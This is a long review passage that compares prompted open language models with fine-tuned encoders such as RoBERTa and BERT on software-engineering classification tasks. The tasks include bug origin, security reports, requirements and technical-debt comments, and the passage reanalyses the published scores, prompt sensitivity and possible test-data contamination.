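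Other tasks show a similar pattern. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* (Altunhan, Kamalı and Tüzün, 2026) examined whether proposed code changes met the linked issue's requirements. Fine-tuned models improved accuracy by 6% and macro-F1 by 15% on average over earlier prompting, which suggests the rarer classes gained most. On patents, Yousefiramandi and Cooney found that a LoRA-tuned Llama-3.2-3B scored about the same as an encoder trained on patent text (0.860 and 0.854). In *LTG at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), which sorted people and organisations in texts into 22 narrative roles, a fine-tuned encoder given only carefully selected passages performed best overall, ahead of LoRA-tuned Llama and Mistral.

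### From Firefox to Chromium and GnuCash

A new project rarely has thousands of labelled comments, so Saha and colleagues also tested their trained models on ten issues from Chromium (another browser) and ten from GnuCash (a personal finance program). They trained the models on comments from the new project alone, from Firefox alone, or from both. The table gives F1 in that order.

| Model | Chromium: 125 comments, 20 solutions | GnuCash: 143 comments, 38 solutions |
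|---|---|---|
| SVM on GPT embeddings | 0.400, 0.688, 0.778 | 0.327, 0.582, 0.688 |
| RoBERTa | 0.571, 0.684, 0.895 | 0.517, 0.507, 0.961 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.171, 0.389, 0.500 | 0.500, 0.550, 0.589 |

After training on Firefox, the SVM and RoBERTa did about as well on Chromium as on Firefox. This suggests that comments from shared discussions had not inflated their Firefox scores much. Llama-3-8B found only seven of Chromium's 20 solutions, while RoBERTa found 13, but with so few solutions the ranking could easily change on another ten issues.

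RoBERTa's score of 0.961 on GnuCash is hard to believe. It found 37 of the 38 solutions with two false alarms, but only 17 before the researchers added GnuCash comments to its training data. On Firefox, where it trained on thousands of comments from the same project, it never scored above 0.692. Some GnuCash comments may have been in both the training and test data, for example if comments were copied to balance the classes and the copies ended up in both. In the Eclipse study, CodeBERT was right on 68% of the test reports that also appeared in training and 50% of the rest, compared with 56% and 52% for Llama. Overlap would therefore help RoBERTa more than Llama, which fits the GnuCash results, though the scores alone can't prove that there was any.

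The researchers did not test the prompted Llama-3-70B on Chromium or GnuCash, where the lack of labels makes prompting most attractive. If the plainest prompt kept its recall and false-alarm rate from Firefox, its F1 would be about 0.51 on Chromium and 0.62 on GnuCash, where solutions are more common. It would trail the Firefox-trained SVM and RoBERTa on Chromium but beat all three transferred models on GnuCash.

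### Could a newer open model close the gap?

Later open models are much better than Llama-3-70B at following instructions. To match RoBERTa on the Firefox comments, a prompted model would have to cut false alarms from 765 to about 270 while finding slightly more solutions. Making it answer "solution" less often would not be enough, because if the trade-off between precision and recall in the ten prompts continued in a straight line, the best possible F1 would be about 0.53.

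Results from other tasks suggest that a newer model would narrow the gap but might not close it. On Yousefiramandi and Cooney's patents, the commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples scored 0.823, 3.7 points behind the fine-tuned Llama with 3 billion parameters. Asking Claude to reason first lowered its score to 0.710. But those patents have their own categories, and on GitHub issues Qwen-2.5-32B overtook SetFit once its prompt included well-chosen examples with explanations. A fair test on Firefox would give a recent open model the annotators' rules and the preceding comments, and give RoBERTa the same comments.

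## Whose fault is the bug? Prompt changes in newer open models

Adding more of the annotators' rules to a prompt can make the labels worse. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) tested recent models on issue reports from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. The models had to decide whether each report described a bug and, if so, whether the package's own code had caused it. The researchers tried 12 changes to a detailed prompt, and deleting a rule worked best.

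The main test uses six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Three are open (DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B), and the other three are commercial Gemini models.

### Intrinsic, extrinsic or not a bug

Suppose an image-resizing package crashes. If its own code fails on empty images, the bug is intrinsic. If the code worked until an incompatible update to a library it depends on, the bug is extrinsic. If the user typed a word where the package requires a width in pixels, the report does not describe a bug.

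The reports come from a dataset labelled by hand in *InEx-Bug* (Wright, Chen and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026). Under its rules, a bug is extrinsic if its cause lies outside the package, even if the maintainers fix it by changing their own code. A "bug in dependency X" is a typical extrinsic bug, but a bug reported in the wrong repository counts as not a bug. If a user reports a library's fault to a package that uses the library, the report could fit either category.

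The distinction matters to researchers who predict bugs from a project's history. They train models on the code changes that introduced earlier bugs, but an extrinsic bug has no such change in the project. *Buggin* (2025) explains that these bugs add noise to the training data when researchers link them to changes that didn't cause them.

Gupta and colleagues used 428 closed reports, of which 214 are not bugs, 107 are intrinsic bugs and 107 are extrinsic bugs. Extrinsic bugs are much rarer in practice, making up only 37 of the 377 reports that Wright and colleagues originally drew at random. The models received every comment on each report, with the maintainers' comments repeated in a separate section. These comments make the task easier than sorting new reports, because maintainers often find the cause during the discussion.

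### Thirteen prompts on thirty reports

The baseline prompt contained definitions, decision rules and seven worked examples. Some of the 12 variants left out a rule, the examples or the request for probabilities. Others changed the layout, order, tone or role. In a pilot, the researchers tested all 13 prompts on 30 reports, ten from each class, using 24 configurations of ten models.

Average accuracy varied little, from 63.9% to 68.2%, but recall of extrinsic bugs ranged from 17.1% to 35.4%. The prompt with the best result on both measures was the baseline without its rule on upstream libraries, the libraries a package depends on. With equal class sizes, accuracy is the average of the three recalls:

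$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{R_{\text{intrinsic}}+R_{\text{extrinsic}}+R_{\text{not a bug}}}{3}$$

A large gain in one class therefore raises accuracy by only a third as much, and losses in the other classes can cancel even that. The 24 configurations produced 240 labels for the extrinsic reports and 480 for the rest. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Prompt | Extrinsic reports, correct labels | Other reports, correct labels | Accuracy |
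|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55 of 240 | 423 of 480 | 66.4% |
| Without the upstream-library rule | 85 of 240 | 406 of 480 | 68.2% |

Deleting the rule increased the number of correct labels by 30 on extrinsic reports but reduced it by 17 on the others, so accuracy rose by only 1.8 points even though recall of extrinsic bugs rose by 12.5.

These 240 labels cover only ten different extrinsic reports, so the pilot was a weak basis for choosing among 13 prompts. The 30 pilot reports also came from the main test dataset. This overlap can't explain the largest gains in the main test, since Gemini 3 Flash found 38 more extrinsic bugs after the deletion and at most ten of them were pilot reports. GPT-OSS-120B found only ten more, so the overlap could matter for its result.

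### Three prompts on 428 reports

Three prompts went on to the main test: the baseline, the version without the upstream-library rule, and one written in a maintainer's voice. Each model labelled every report three times with each prompt, and the most common label counted. The table shows macro-F1, with the number of correct labels in brackets. A dagger marks a significant improvement over the baseline.

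| Model | Baseline | Rule deleted | Maintainer's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.765 (335) | 0.779 (339) | 0.765 (335) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.718 (320) | 0.753 (327) | 0.755 (331) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.689 (312) | 0.735† (322) | 0.704 (316) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.722 (323) | 0.801† (349) | 0.743 (332) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.649 (307) | 0.769† (337) | 0.669 (311) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.626 (302) | 0.733† (326) | 0.631 (303) |

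Deleting the rule raised every model's score, by 1.4 to 4.6 points for the open models and 7.9 to 11.9 points for the Gemini models. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-R1's gain was significant. The open models started from higher scores on average, which left them less room to improve.

The choice of prompt changed which model came first. GPT-OSS-120B led with the baseline prompt and the maintainer's voice prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro led when the rule was removed. With the baseline, even GPT-OSS-20B beat two of the three Gemini models. Researchers who compare the models with only one of these prompts could therefore choose a different model depending on which prompt they use.

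DeepSeek-R1's gain of ten correct labels was statistically significant, but GPT-OSS-20B's gain of 11 with the maintainer's voice was not. McNemar's test, used for both comparisons, considers only the reports that exactly one of the two prompts labels correctly. If a new prompt corrects 12 labels and spoils two, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. If it corrects 30 and spoils 20, the net gain is also ten, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B's new prompt must therefore have spoiled more correct labels than DeepSeek-R1's did.

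### Deleting a rule is not rewording

The rule on upstream libraries was part of the instructions for telling the classes apart, so deleting it changed the task definition as well as the wording, and the resulting gains don't strictly measure prompt sensitivity. The maintainer's voice is a better test of prompt sensitivity because it was meant to change the tone and keep the rules. It changed macro-F1 by 1.6 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the deletion, and none of its gains over the baseline was significant. In the pilot, combining the two changes did no better than the deletion alone.

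Rewording also changed the scores less than it had for the 2023 models on developer comments, where scores from two prompts that differed only in wording were 3.6 points apart on average. But the tasks and sample sizes differ, and the npm prompts included full definitions and examples, so reasoning may not be why these models were steadier.

Gupta and colleagues relate the benefit of the deletion to earlier findings that extra context can distract a model. But a general distraction should affect all three classes, and here the gains were concentrated in one. The published recalls and accuracies give these counts for three of the models:

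| Model | Extrinsic bugs found, of 107 | Other reports labelled correctly, of 321 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64 → 74 | 271 → 265 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 → 66 | 279 → 271 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 54 | 279 → 272 |

All three models found more extrinsic bugs and did slightly worse on everything else. The rule had probably made them use the extrinsic label less often, perhaps in the unclear cases where a user reports a library's fault to a package that depends on it. Replacing the rule with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would help to test this. If the gains remained, the harm came from the rule's content rather than the prompt's length.

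The benefit also depends on how common extrinsic bugs are. They make up 25% of the test reports but only about 10% of the original random sample, excluding reports whose cause was unknown. If extrinsic bugs made up that smaller share and each model's recall for each class stayed the same, deleting the rule would raise Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 1.4 points instead of 7 and lower GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.7 points. A project might still prefer the shorter prompt if it cares more about catching extrinsic bugs than about getting the most labels right overall.

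Rules are often useful in other tasks. Nakamura and colleagues compared 64 combinations of prompt components on political and social texts. Explicit classification rules raised agreement with human labels the most, by about 3 points. That figure is an average over many texts and models, so a particular rule may not help. A developer can delete rules one at a time and check the recall of each class on labelled reports.

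### How much changes with the same prompt?

The models ran at a temperature of 0.2, which adds some randomness to their output, so labels could change between runs of the same prompt. All three runs agreed on 81.5% to 97.2% of the reports, depending on the model and prompt, with an average of 89.5%. Agreement was lowest for extrinsic bugs, at 80.1%, compared with 94.1% for intrinsic bugs and 91.9% for reports that were not bugs.

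These figures can be turned into a flip rate. When two runs agree and the third differs, two of the three possible pairs disagree. About 10.2% of the reports had such a split, and on another 0.3% all three labels differed. The average flip rate between two runs is therefore

$$\frac{2}{3}\times10.2\%+0.3\%\approx7.1\%$$

That is about 30 of the 428 reports. If each changed label were as likely to become right as wrong, the number of correct labels would typically differ by five or six between runs. GPT-OSS-120B's gain of four from deleting the rule is smaller than that, while Gemini 3 Flash's gain of 30 is much larger.

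Taking the most common of three labels reduces this variation. Suppose a model calls a report extrinsic in 90% of runs and intrinsic in the other 10%. The chance that intrinsic wins the vote is

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

so voting cuts the chance of the unusual label from 10% to about 3%, at three times the cost. It does nothing for reports that the model mislabels every time.

The researchers did not publish how often labels changed between prompts. The counts in the previous table imply that deleting the rule changed at least 16 labels for GPT-OSS-120B and at least 46 for Gemini 3 Flash.

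### Two questions instead of one

The most common error was to label an extrinsic bug as not a bug, which accounted for 609 of the 1,875 wrong labels. Gupta and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse the models' written reasoning. In 27% of these cases, it judged that the model had first reached the right label and then abandoned it. Its judgements matched human ones more than 90% of the time, but the researchers checked only 20 replies. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it arrives at its label.

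They then split the task into two prompts. The first asks whether the report describes a genuine bug, whatever its origin, and has two new rules intended to stop the model from dismissing a bug because the package isn't to blame. A Gemini model then rechecks the reports dismissed as not bugs. The second prompt asks where the bug came from.

| Open model | Macro-F1, one prompt → two stages | Correct labels, of 428 |
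|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.779 → 0.802 | 339 → 347 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.753 → 0.769 | 327 → 335 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.735 → 0.743 | 322 → 314 |

Macro-F1 rose slightly for all three open models, though DeepSeek-R1 labelled eight fewer reports correctly. The best two-stage result came from Gemini 3 Flash, which labelled 354 reports correctly, only five more than the best single prompt. GPT-OSS-20B did better with just the two questions, without the extra stage and rules, labelling 343 reports correctly with a macro-F1 of 0.787.

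GPT-OSS-120B still made errors that a further rule would need to address. It mistook 46 non-bug reports for bugs, dismissed 16 real bugs and gave the wrong origin for 19. The researchers attribute the pipeline's limits to extrinsic bugs that the first stage dismisses, but for this model false alarms were much more common.

The pipeline was designed using errors on the same 428 reports, so its small gains might not carry over to new ones. On 30 new reports, the six models' accuracy ranged from 80% to 93%, which is encouraging, but the study gives no single-prompt scores on those 30 for comparison.

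The study also did not test a fine-tuned encoder. BuggIn, a classifier trained on word counts, reached an F1 of 0.78 for intrinsic bugs, but on different data and with only two classes. A SetFit model trained on part of the npm dataset would be a fairer comparison. On NASA's F Prime reports, SetFit's scores levelled off at around 40 examples per class, and the npm dataset has 107 even in its smaller classes. The comparison should also include an encoder that accepts long discussions.

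### Other tests of recent models

In *Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering*, Al Hasan, Quadir and Tawhid (2026) gave open models 3,200 code changes to sort into six types, such as fix, feature and documentation. Some prompts had no examples, some included examples, and some asked the models to reason first. The table shows accuracy.

| Model | No examples | Examples | Reasoning first |
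|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 56.5% | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.2% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.6% | 61.5% | 53.2% |

DeepSeek-R1-32B, a much smaller model than the DeepSeek-R1 in the npm test, varied by only 2.5 points. Mistral-7B varied by 28 points. It had the highest accuracy of any model when given examples, but that result is suspect because its other scores are close to those of a classifier that gives every change the same label. Its precision was 0.382 and its F1 was 0.471, both weighted by class size. A single-label classifier that is right 61.5% of the time would score 0.379 and 0.469.

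Mistral therefore probably gave nearly every change the same label. Al Hasan and colleagues describe their dataset as having six classes of roughly equal size, so Mistral would have been right only about 17% of the time. Either the scored data were not balanced or the results contain an error, so the 28-point difference is poor evidence that examples help.

Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment that varied only the definitions of functional and non-functional requirements. In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, they had Qwen3-32B write 9,000 variants and tested them on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all older than GPT-OSS. The reported prediction errors imply that the standard deviation of average F1 across the variants was about 0.075. Definitions with many compound nouns, long words and lists joined by "and" tended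 to give worse results.

Some of that variation may come from changes in meaning. Qwen3 was instructed to increase or decrease features such as sentence length, and a much shorter definition may leave out part of the rule. Motger and colleagues predicted about 42% of the variance in F1 from grammar and word statistics. This figure may be too high for new definitions, because variants of the same original could appear in both the training and test data.

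In *BT-APE*, Zadenoori, Alhoshan and colleagues (2026) had the same five models revise their prompts in response to their errors. Definitions based on expert knowledge gave better results early on, but repeated revision partly made up for a poor start. Shorter prompts with simpler sentences also tended to do better. An expert's rule is therefore a sensible starting point, though a short version may work better than a complete one.

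Recent open reasoning models' scores on general benchmarks seem fairly steady when the prompt changes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) tested prompts that varied in wording, level of detail, answer format and position of the question. Averaging eight runs per prompt removed most of the chance variation. The standard deviation across prompts was 1.1 to 1.9 points for GPT-OSS-20B and below 1 point for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Nemotron 3 Nano. *ReasonIF* (2025) also found that rewording had little effect on how well three open reasoning models followed instructions, though it compared only two prompts. Neither result shows how many individual answers changed.

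Changes in individual labels can be useful in themselves. In *Exploring Fine-Grained Bug Report Categorization with Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering*, Koyuncu (2026) collected 221,184 labels for 1,024 bug reports. According to the study's replication package (2024), each report received 216 labels, one for each combination of six models, nine types of prompt and four output settings. Some models and prompts gave consistent labels, while others gave labels that varied considerably.

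Koyuncu used the agreements and disagreements to find unclear reports and mistakes by the human annotators, and published a corrected dataset. If nearly all 216 labels for a report match one another but not the annotator's label, the annotator may have made a mistake. However, models can all make the same mistake, so a person still has to read the report before changing its label.

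## Security reports, requirements and technical debt: does the pattern hold?

Fine-tuned encoders with enough labelled examples usually beat prompted open models on developer comments and issue reports, with exceptions that included a small set of app reviews. There are several more exceptions among security reports, requirements and code comments about technical debt. Some are due to a shortage of training examples, and others to the choice of score or to an encoder that had very little training.

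### Finding security reports

A security bug report describes a fault that an attacker could exploit. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction*, Soltaniani, Razzaq and Ghafari (2026) compared ways of separating these reports from other bug reports. They used 41,940 reports from the Chromium browser, 1.9% of which concern security, and 1,000 reports from each of four other projects. They trained on the older half of each dataset and tested on the newer half.

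They prompted two commercial models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no open ones. They fine-tuned two encoders, BERT and DistilBERT, and two small open text-generating models, DistilGPT-2 and Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B. Their main score is the G-measure, which combines recall with the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary reports that a classifier wrongly flags:

$$\text{False-alarm rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad G=\frac{2\times\text{Recall}\times(1-\text{False-alarm rate})}{\text{Recall}+(1-\text{False-alarm rate})}$$

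Here *TN*, the true negatives, are the ordinary reports that the classifier correctly leaves alone. The G-measure is high only if a classifier recognises both kinds of report. These are the averages over the five datasets:

| Model | G-measure | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 18% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 5% | 0.22 |
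| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1% | 0.47 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 2% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 3% | 0.35 |
| DistilGPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 6% | 0.21 |

The G-measure of 77% reported for "prompted proprietary models" in the paper's summary is Gemini's score alone. GPT-4.1 had the same prompt and did worse than three of the four fine-tuned models. The prompt may explain part of the difference. It lists null pointers as examples of vulnerabilities, but also instructs the model to treat functional errors with no clear exploit path as ordinary. A crash caused by a null pointer fits both descriptions. Soltaniani and colleagues found no significant effect from adding examples and did not report results for other wordings.

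Gemini has the best G-measure and DistilBERT the best F1. The two scores rank the models differently because the G-measure does not depend on how rare security reports are. In the Chromium test half, 437 of 20,970 reports concern security. Gemini found about 398 of them and raised about 3,900 false alarms, while DistilBERT found about 323 and raised about 66. Their G-measures are almost the same (0.86 and 0.85), but their F1 scores are 0.17 and 0.79.

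Chromium is also the only dataset with many security reports for the fine-tuned models to learn from. DistilBERT trained on 371 of them and found 74% of the security reports in the test half. On the other four projects, it trained on 24 to 82 security reports and found 19% to 39%. As with the neutral app reviews, the number of examples in the rare class seems to matter more than the size of the whole dataset.

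### Twenty security reports in a thousand

Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 concern security. With a recall of 74%, Gemini finds about 15 of them. With a precision of 22%, it flags about 67 reports in total, so about 52 are false alarms.

A real project with so few security reports would probably see many more false alarms. The 22% is an average over test sets in which 2% to 19% of reports concern security, and precision falls as security reports become rarer. At its false-alarm rate of 18%, Gemini would wrongly flag about 176 of the 980 ordinary reports. Its precision would then be 8%, close to its 9% on Chromium.

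| | Security reports found, of 20 | False alarms, from average precision | False alarms, from average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 52 | 176 |
| DistilBERT | 7 | 2 | 10 |

A company with a security team might prefer Gemini. The team would read about 190 reports instead of 1,000 and miss five of the 20 security reports. A volunteer maintainer with an hour a week would get more from DistilBERT, which flags about 17 reports but misses 13 of the 20. DistilBERT runs on the project's own machines, so the project doesn't have to send details of unfixed flaws to an outside company. The fine-tuned models were also much faster, labelling the Chromium reports in 10 to 47 minutes, while Gemini took more than 50 hours.

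DistilBERT computes a probability for each label, so a project could lower the probability at which it flags a report. It would then find more security reports but also raise more false alarms. Soltaniani and colleagues give only one pair of precision and recall values per dataset, so we can't tell from their results how many false alarms DistilBERT would raise if it found as many security reports as Gemini.

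### Sixteen prompts for requirements

Binkhonain and Alfayaz (2025), in *Are Prompts All You Need?*, varied the prompt and also fine-tuned BERT. They used two public datasets, PROMISE and SecReq. PROMISE has 625 requirements, 255 functional and 370 non-functional. The non-functional ones are further divided into kinds such as usability, performance and legal. SecReq has 510 requirements, 187 of which concern security.

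Each model received 16 prompts per task. The prompts had zero, one, three or five examples, and each of these four versions was used alone, with the role of an experienced requirements analyst, with a request to reason step by step, and with both. Two of the five models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.2-3B, are open. The table gives the lowest and highest macro-F1 over the 16 prompts, with the mean in brackets.

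| Model | Functional or non-functional | Ten kinds of non-functional requirement | Security or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 to 0.89 (0.80) | 0.79 to 0.94 (0.87) | 0.48 to 0.81 (0.76) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.25 to 0.79 (0.52) | 0.56 to 0.89 (0.74) | 0.13 to 0.85 (0.58) |
| Best commercial model and prompt | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

Binkhonain and Alfayaz conclude that prompted models can match or exceed the fine-tuned encoder. This is true of the best prompts, which they used the test data to pick from 80 combinations of model and prompt. In the functional task, two of DeepSeek-V3's 16 prompts beat BERT, two tied and 12 did worse. A developer who chose one of these prompts without labelled data would probably have got a worse classifier than BERT.

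The test sets are also small, because the researchers kept only 10% of each dataset for testing. The functional task has about 63 test requirements, so the gap between 0.92 and 0.87 is about three requirements.

Llama scored 0.13 on security with a prompt that included five examples and the analyst's role. Giving every requirement the same label would score 0.27 or 0.39, depending on the label, so most of Llama's replies probably contained no usable label. Adding a request to reason raised the score to 0.78. Much of Llama's spread of 0.72 may therefore reflect the form of its replies rather than its judgement of the requirements.

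### BERT's failure on ten classes

BERT scored 0.31 on the ten kinds of non-functional requirement, and every prompted model beat it with every prompt, the clearest reversal in these studies. BERT had about 295 training requirements for the ten classes, and only eight of them concerned fault tolerance. Five passes in batches of 32 gave it only about 50 weight updates. A prompted model has an advantage here because it can get most of what it needs from class names such as "legal" and "usability".

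Even so, 0.31 is far below what other researchers have got from trained classifiers. *How Effective are Generative Large Language Models in Performing Requirements Classification?* (Alhoshan, Ferrari and Zhao, 2025) cites an older, simpler neural network that reached an F1 of 0.78 on the finer classes. Longer training would probably have helped BERT a good deal, and SetFit would have been a more suitable comparison with so few labelled examples.

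Alhoshan and colleagues found the opposite on tasks with several classes. In more than 400 experiments, they prompted the open models Bloom, Gemma and Llama and compared the best results with earlier ones from encoders that had no training on requirements. The encoders, which turned each requirement and each label name into a vector and picked the closest label, did better on these tasks. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than the three prompted models, which may account for its better results on PROMISE.

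### Requirements with carefully chosen examples

Binkhonain and Alfayaz chose their examples at random. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, instead looked for labelled requirements similar to the one the model had to classify. Their best method, TF-IDF, gives extra weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the collection. If a requirement mentions encryption, the prompt will tend to include others that mention it.

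The table shows F1 scores, weighted by class size, for separating functional from non-functional requirements on PROMISE. Tang and colleagues took the encoder scores from earlier papers.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3-4B, prompted | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompted | 0.48 |
| Best fine-tuned encoder, based on RoBERTa | 0.94 |
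| Fine-tuned BERT models | 0.92 |

Llama-3.1-8B beats the best encoder by only one point, or about six of the 625 requirements, and different papers may have split the data differently, so the two methods are practically equal here. This is still a good result for an open model with 8 billion parameters, but it needs a pool of labelled requirements to pick examples from.

Adding more examples to the prompt did not always help. On PURE, a dataset of 6,118 labelled sentences from requirements documents, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly got worse, while Mistral-7B kept improving. Llama-3.2-3B got worse from the start, and on PROMISE, with more than 20 examples, it either labelled everything functional or guessed. In Binkhonain and Alfayaz's functional task, a single example lowered its score from 0.67 to 0.40. Zadenoori and colleagues report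 that prompts with examples have generally given the best results for requirements, but the Llama-3.2-3B results are a reason to check this before relying on examples with a very small model.

Label definitions are another source of variation. Students labelled most of PROMISE, and a later team relabelled it because one requirement can have both a functional and a quality side. For example, "The system shall encrypt each message within one second" describes both what the software does and how fast it must do it. Motger and colleagues tested their reworded definitions on these same 625 requirements, keeping the examples in the prompt fixed. Features of the definitions' wording predicted between 38% and 42% of the variance in precision, recall and two F-scores.

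### Technical debt and four keywords

Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut in the code creates for later. When a developer admits to a shortcut in a comment, such as "TODO: make efficient", researchers call it self-admitted technical debt.

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for SATD*, Sheikhaei, Tian and colleagues (2024) used 62,275 comments from ten Java projects. Developers admit technical debt in 7.2% of the comments. They prompted Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from 2022 with 11 billion parameters, and fine-tuned BERT, CodeBERT and the smaller Flan-T5 models. For each test project, they trained on the other nine. All four prompts defined technical debt, and three also listed keywords that often signal it.

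| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without keywords | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Prompt with 15 keywords from GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Prompt with TODO, FIXME, HACK, Workaround | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Prompt with TODO, FIXME, HACK, XXX | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Search for TODO, FIXME, HACK, XXX, no model | | | 0.74 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | | | 0.81 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | | | 0.84 |

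Most of the 0.42 spread in F1 across the prompts comes from adding four keywords, which changes the labelling rule. Replacing one keyword, "XXX", with "Workaround" changed F1 by only 0.035. The best prompt scored barely higher than a plain search for the same four keywords. Adding examples didn't help, and F1 fell to 0.65 with 20 of them. Even the smallest fine-tuned Flan-T5, with 77 million parameters, scored 0.82.

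The labels may be biased towards the keywords. An earlier team had rechecked 434 comments that contained a strong keyword but were labelled "no technical debt", and changed 426 of those labels. It did not recheck comments without those keywords, so the corrections made the keywords look more reliable.

Fine-tuning had a much smaller advantage in a second task, where the models sorted 789 technical-debt comments into six types. Given a description of each type and ten similar examples, prompted Flan-T5-XXL classified 57.2% of the comments correctly. It did better than the two smallest fine-tuned Flan-T5 models (53.7% and 56.5%) and about as well as fine-tuned BERT (57.6%), but worse than fine-tuned CodeBERT (61.1%) and Flan-T5-XL (62.0%). The fine-tuned models had only about 710 comments to train on, and 15 comments in the whole dataset were about documentation.

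Describing the types in the prompt also helped the model reply with a permitted label. When the prompt had one example and no descriptions, the model gave no permitted label for 168 of the 789 comments. The researchers recorded all 168 as the most common type, so some may have been correct by chance.

### Technical debt in test code

For *A First Look at the Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code*, Islam, Opu and colleagues (2025) read 50,000 comments from test code. After they removed generated and non-English comments, only 1.28% of the rest admitted technical debt. The table shows the results on a test set of 6,531 unique comments, 113 of which admit technical debt. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

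| Method | F1 | Found, of 113 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, prompt with the four keywords | 0.63 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-5, prompt with two examples | 0.46 | 104 | 233 |
| BERT, as its developers released it | 0.69 | 66 | 13 |
| BERT, retrained on test code | 0.52 | 49 | 26 |
| Search for keywords, no model | 0.70 | 63 | 3 |

The only open models Islam and colleagues prompted are from the Flan-T5 family, so the table doesn't show what a recent open model could do. Flan-T5-XL's F1 scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.63 across five prompts without examples, and the prompt without keywords scored lowest.

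Here a prompted open model beat an encoder that the researchers had trained on the same kind of text. The retrained BERT learned from about 26,000 comments, of which 403 were cases of technical debt. Islam and colleagues suggest that the released version did better because its training data were larger and more varied. For a rare class, a model trained on many labels from elsewhere may therefore be more useful than one trained on a few hundred local ones.

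GPT-5 found nearly all the technical debt but flagged more than three comments for every real case. Gemini had the same problem with security reports, while the other methods had the opposite one. Some of GPT-5's false alarms depend on how the annotators defined technical debt. They didn't count a comment explaining that the code waits a second "to avoid flakiness", though a developer could reasonably call the wait a workaround. They did count comments about disabled tests, which the keyword search missed because such comments often contain no TODO or FIXME. A prompt could state both rules in two sentences.

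Islam and colleagues explain the generally low scores by the particular way in which developers write about technical debt in test code. Rarity alone can explain much of the drop for Flan-T5-XXL. With the four-keyword prompt, its F1 was 0.75 on the older comments and 0.47 on test code. Its recall hardly changed, from 76% to 79%, and its false-alarm rate rose only from about 2.1% to 2.7%. If 7.2% of the test-code comments had admitted technical debt, as in the older dataset, those rates would have given an F1 of

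$$\frac{2\times0.79\times0.072}{0.79\times0.072+0.027\times0.928+0.072}\approx0.74$$

Researchers should therefore not compare F1 scores for a rare class between datasets unless the class is about equally common in both.

### Could the models have seen the test data?

PROMISE and the older technical-debt comments have been public for years, and many papers quote from them. The web pages used to train a text-generating model may therefore include the test items with their labels, a problem known as contamination. Contamination would mainly inflate the scores of prompted models, because BERT was trained in 2018 on books and Wikipedia.

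Soltaniani and colleagues sorted the data by date, which keeps newer reports out of the fine-tuned models' training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash may still have seen those reports in training, because both models date from 2025 and researchers were already using these security reports by 2019.

Two results give some evidence against large-scale memorising. DeepSeek-V3's macro-F1 on PROMISE fell as low as 0.57 with one prompt, which would be surprising if the model could simply recall the labels, although a prompt can also fail to trigger recall. The evidence is clearer for Flan-T5-XXL, which came out before Islam and colleagues had labelled their comments but recognised technical debt about as well in those comments as in the older dataset.

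Tang and colleagues also relabelled PROMISE to fit a newer international standard for software quality. Recalling the old labels would not help a model with requirements whose class had changed, so comparing its scores on changed and unchanged requirements would help test whether it relies on recall. A project can avoid this problem by testing on reports its users wrote after the model's release.

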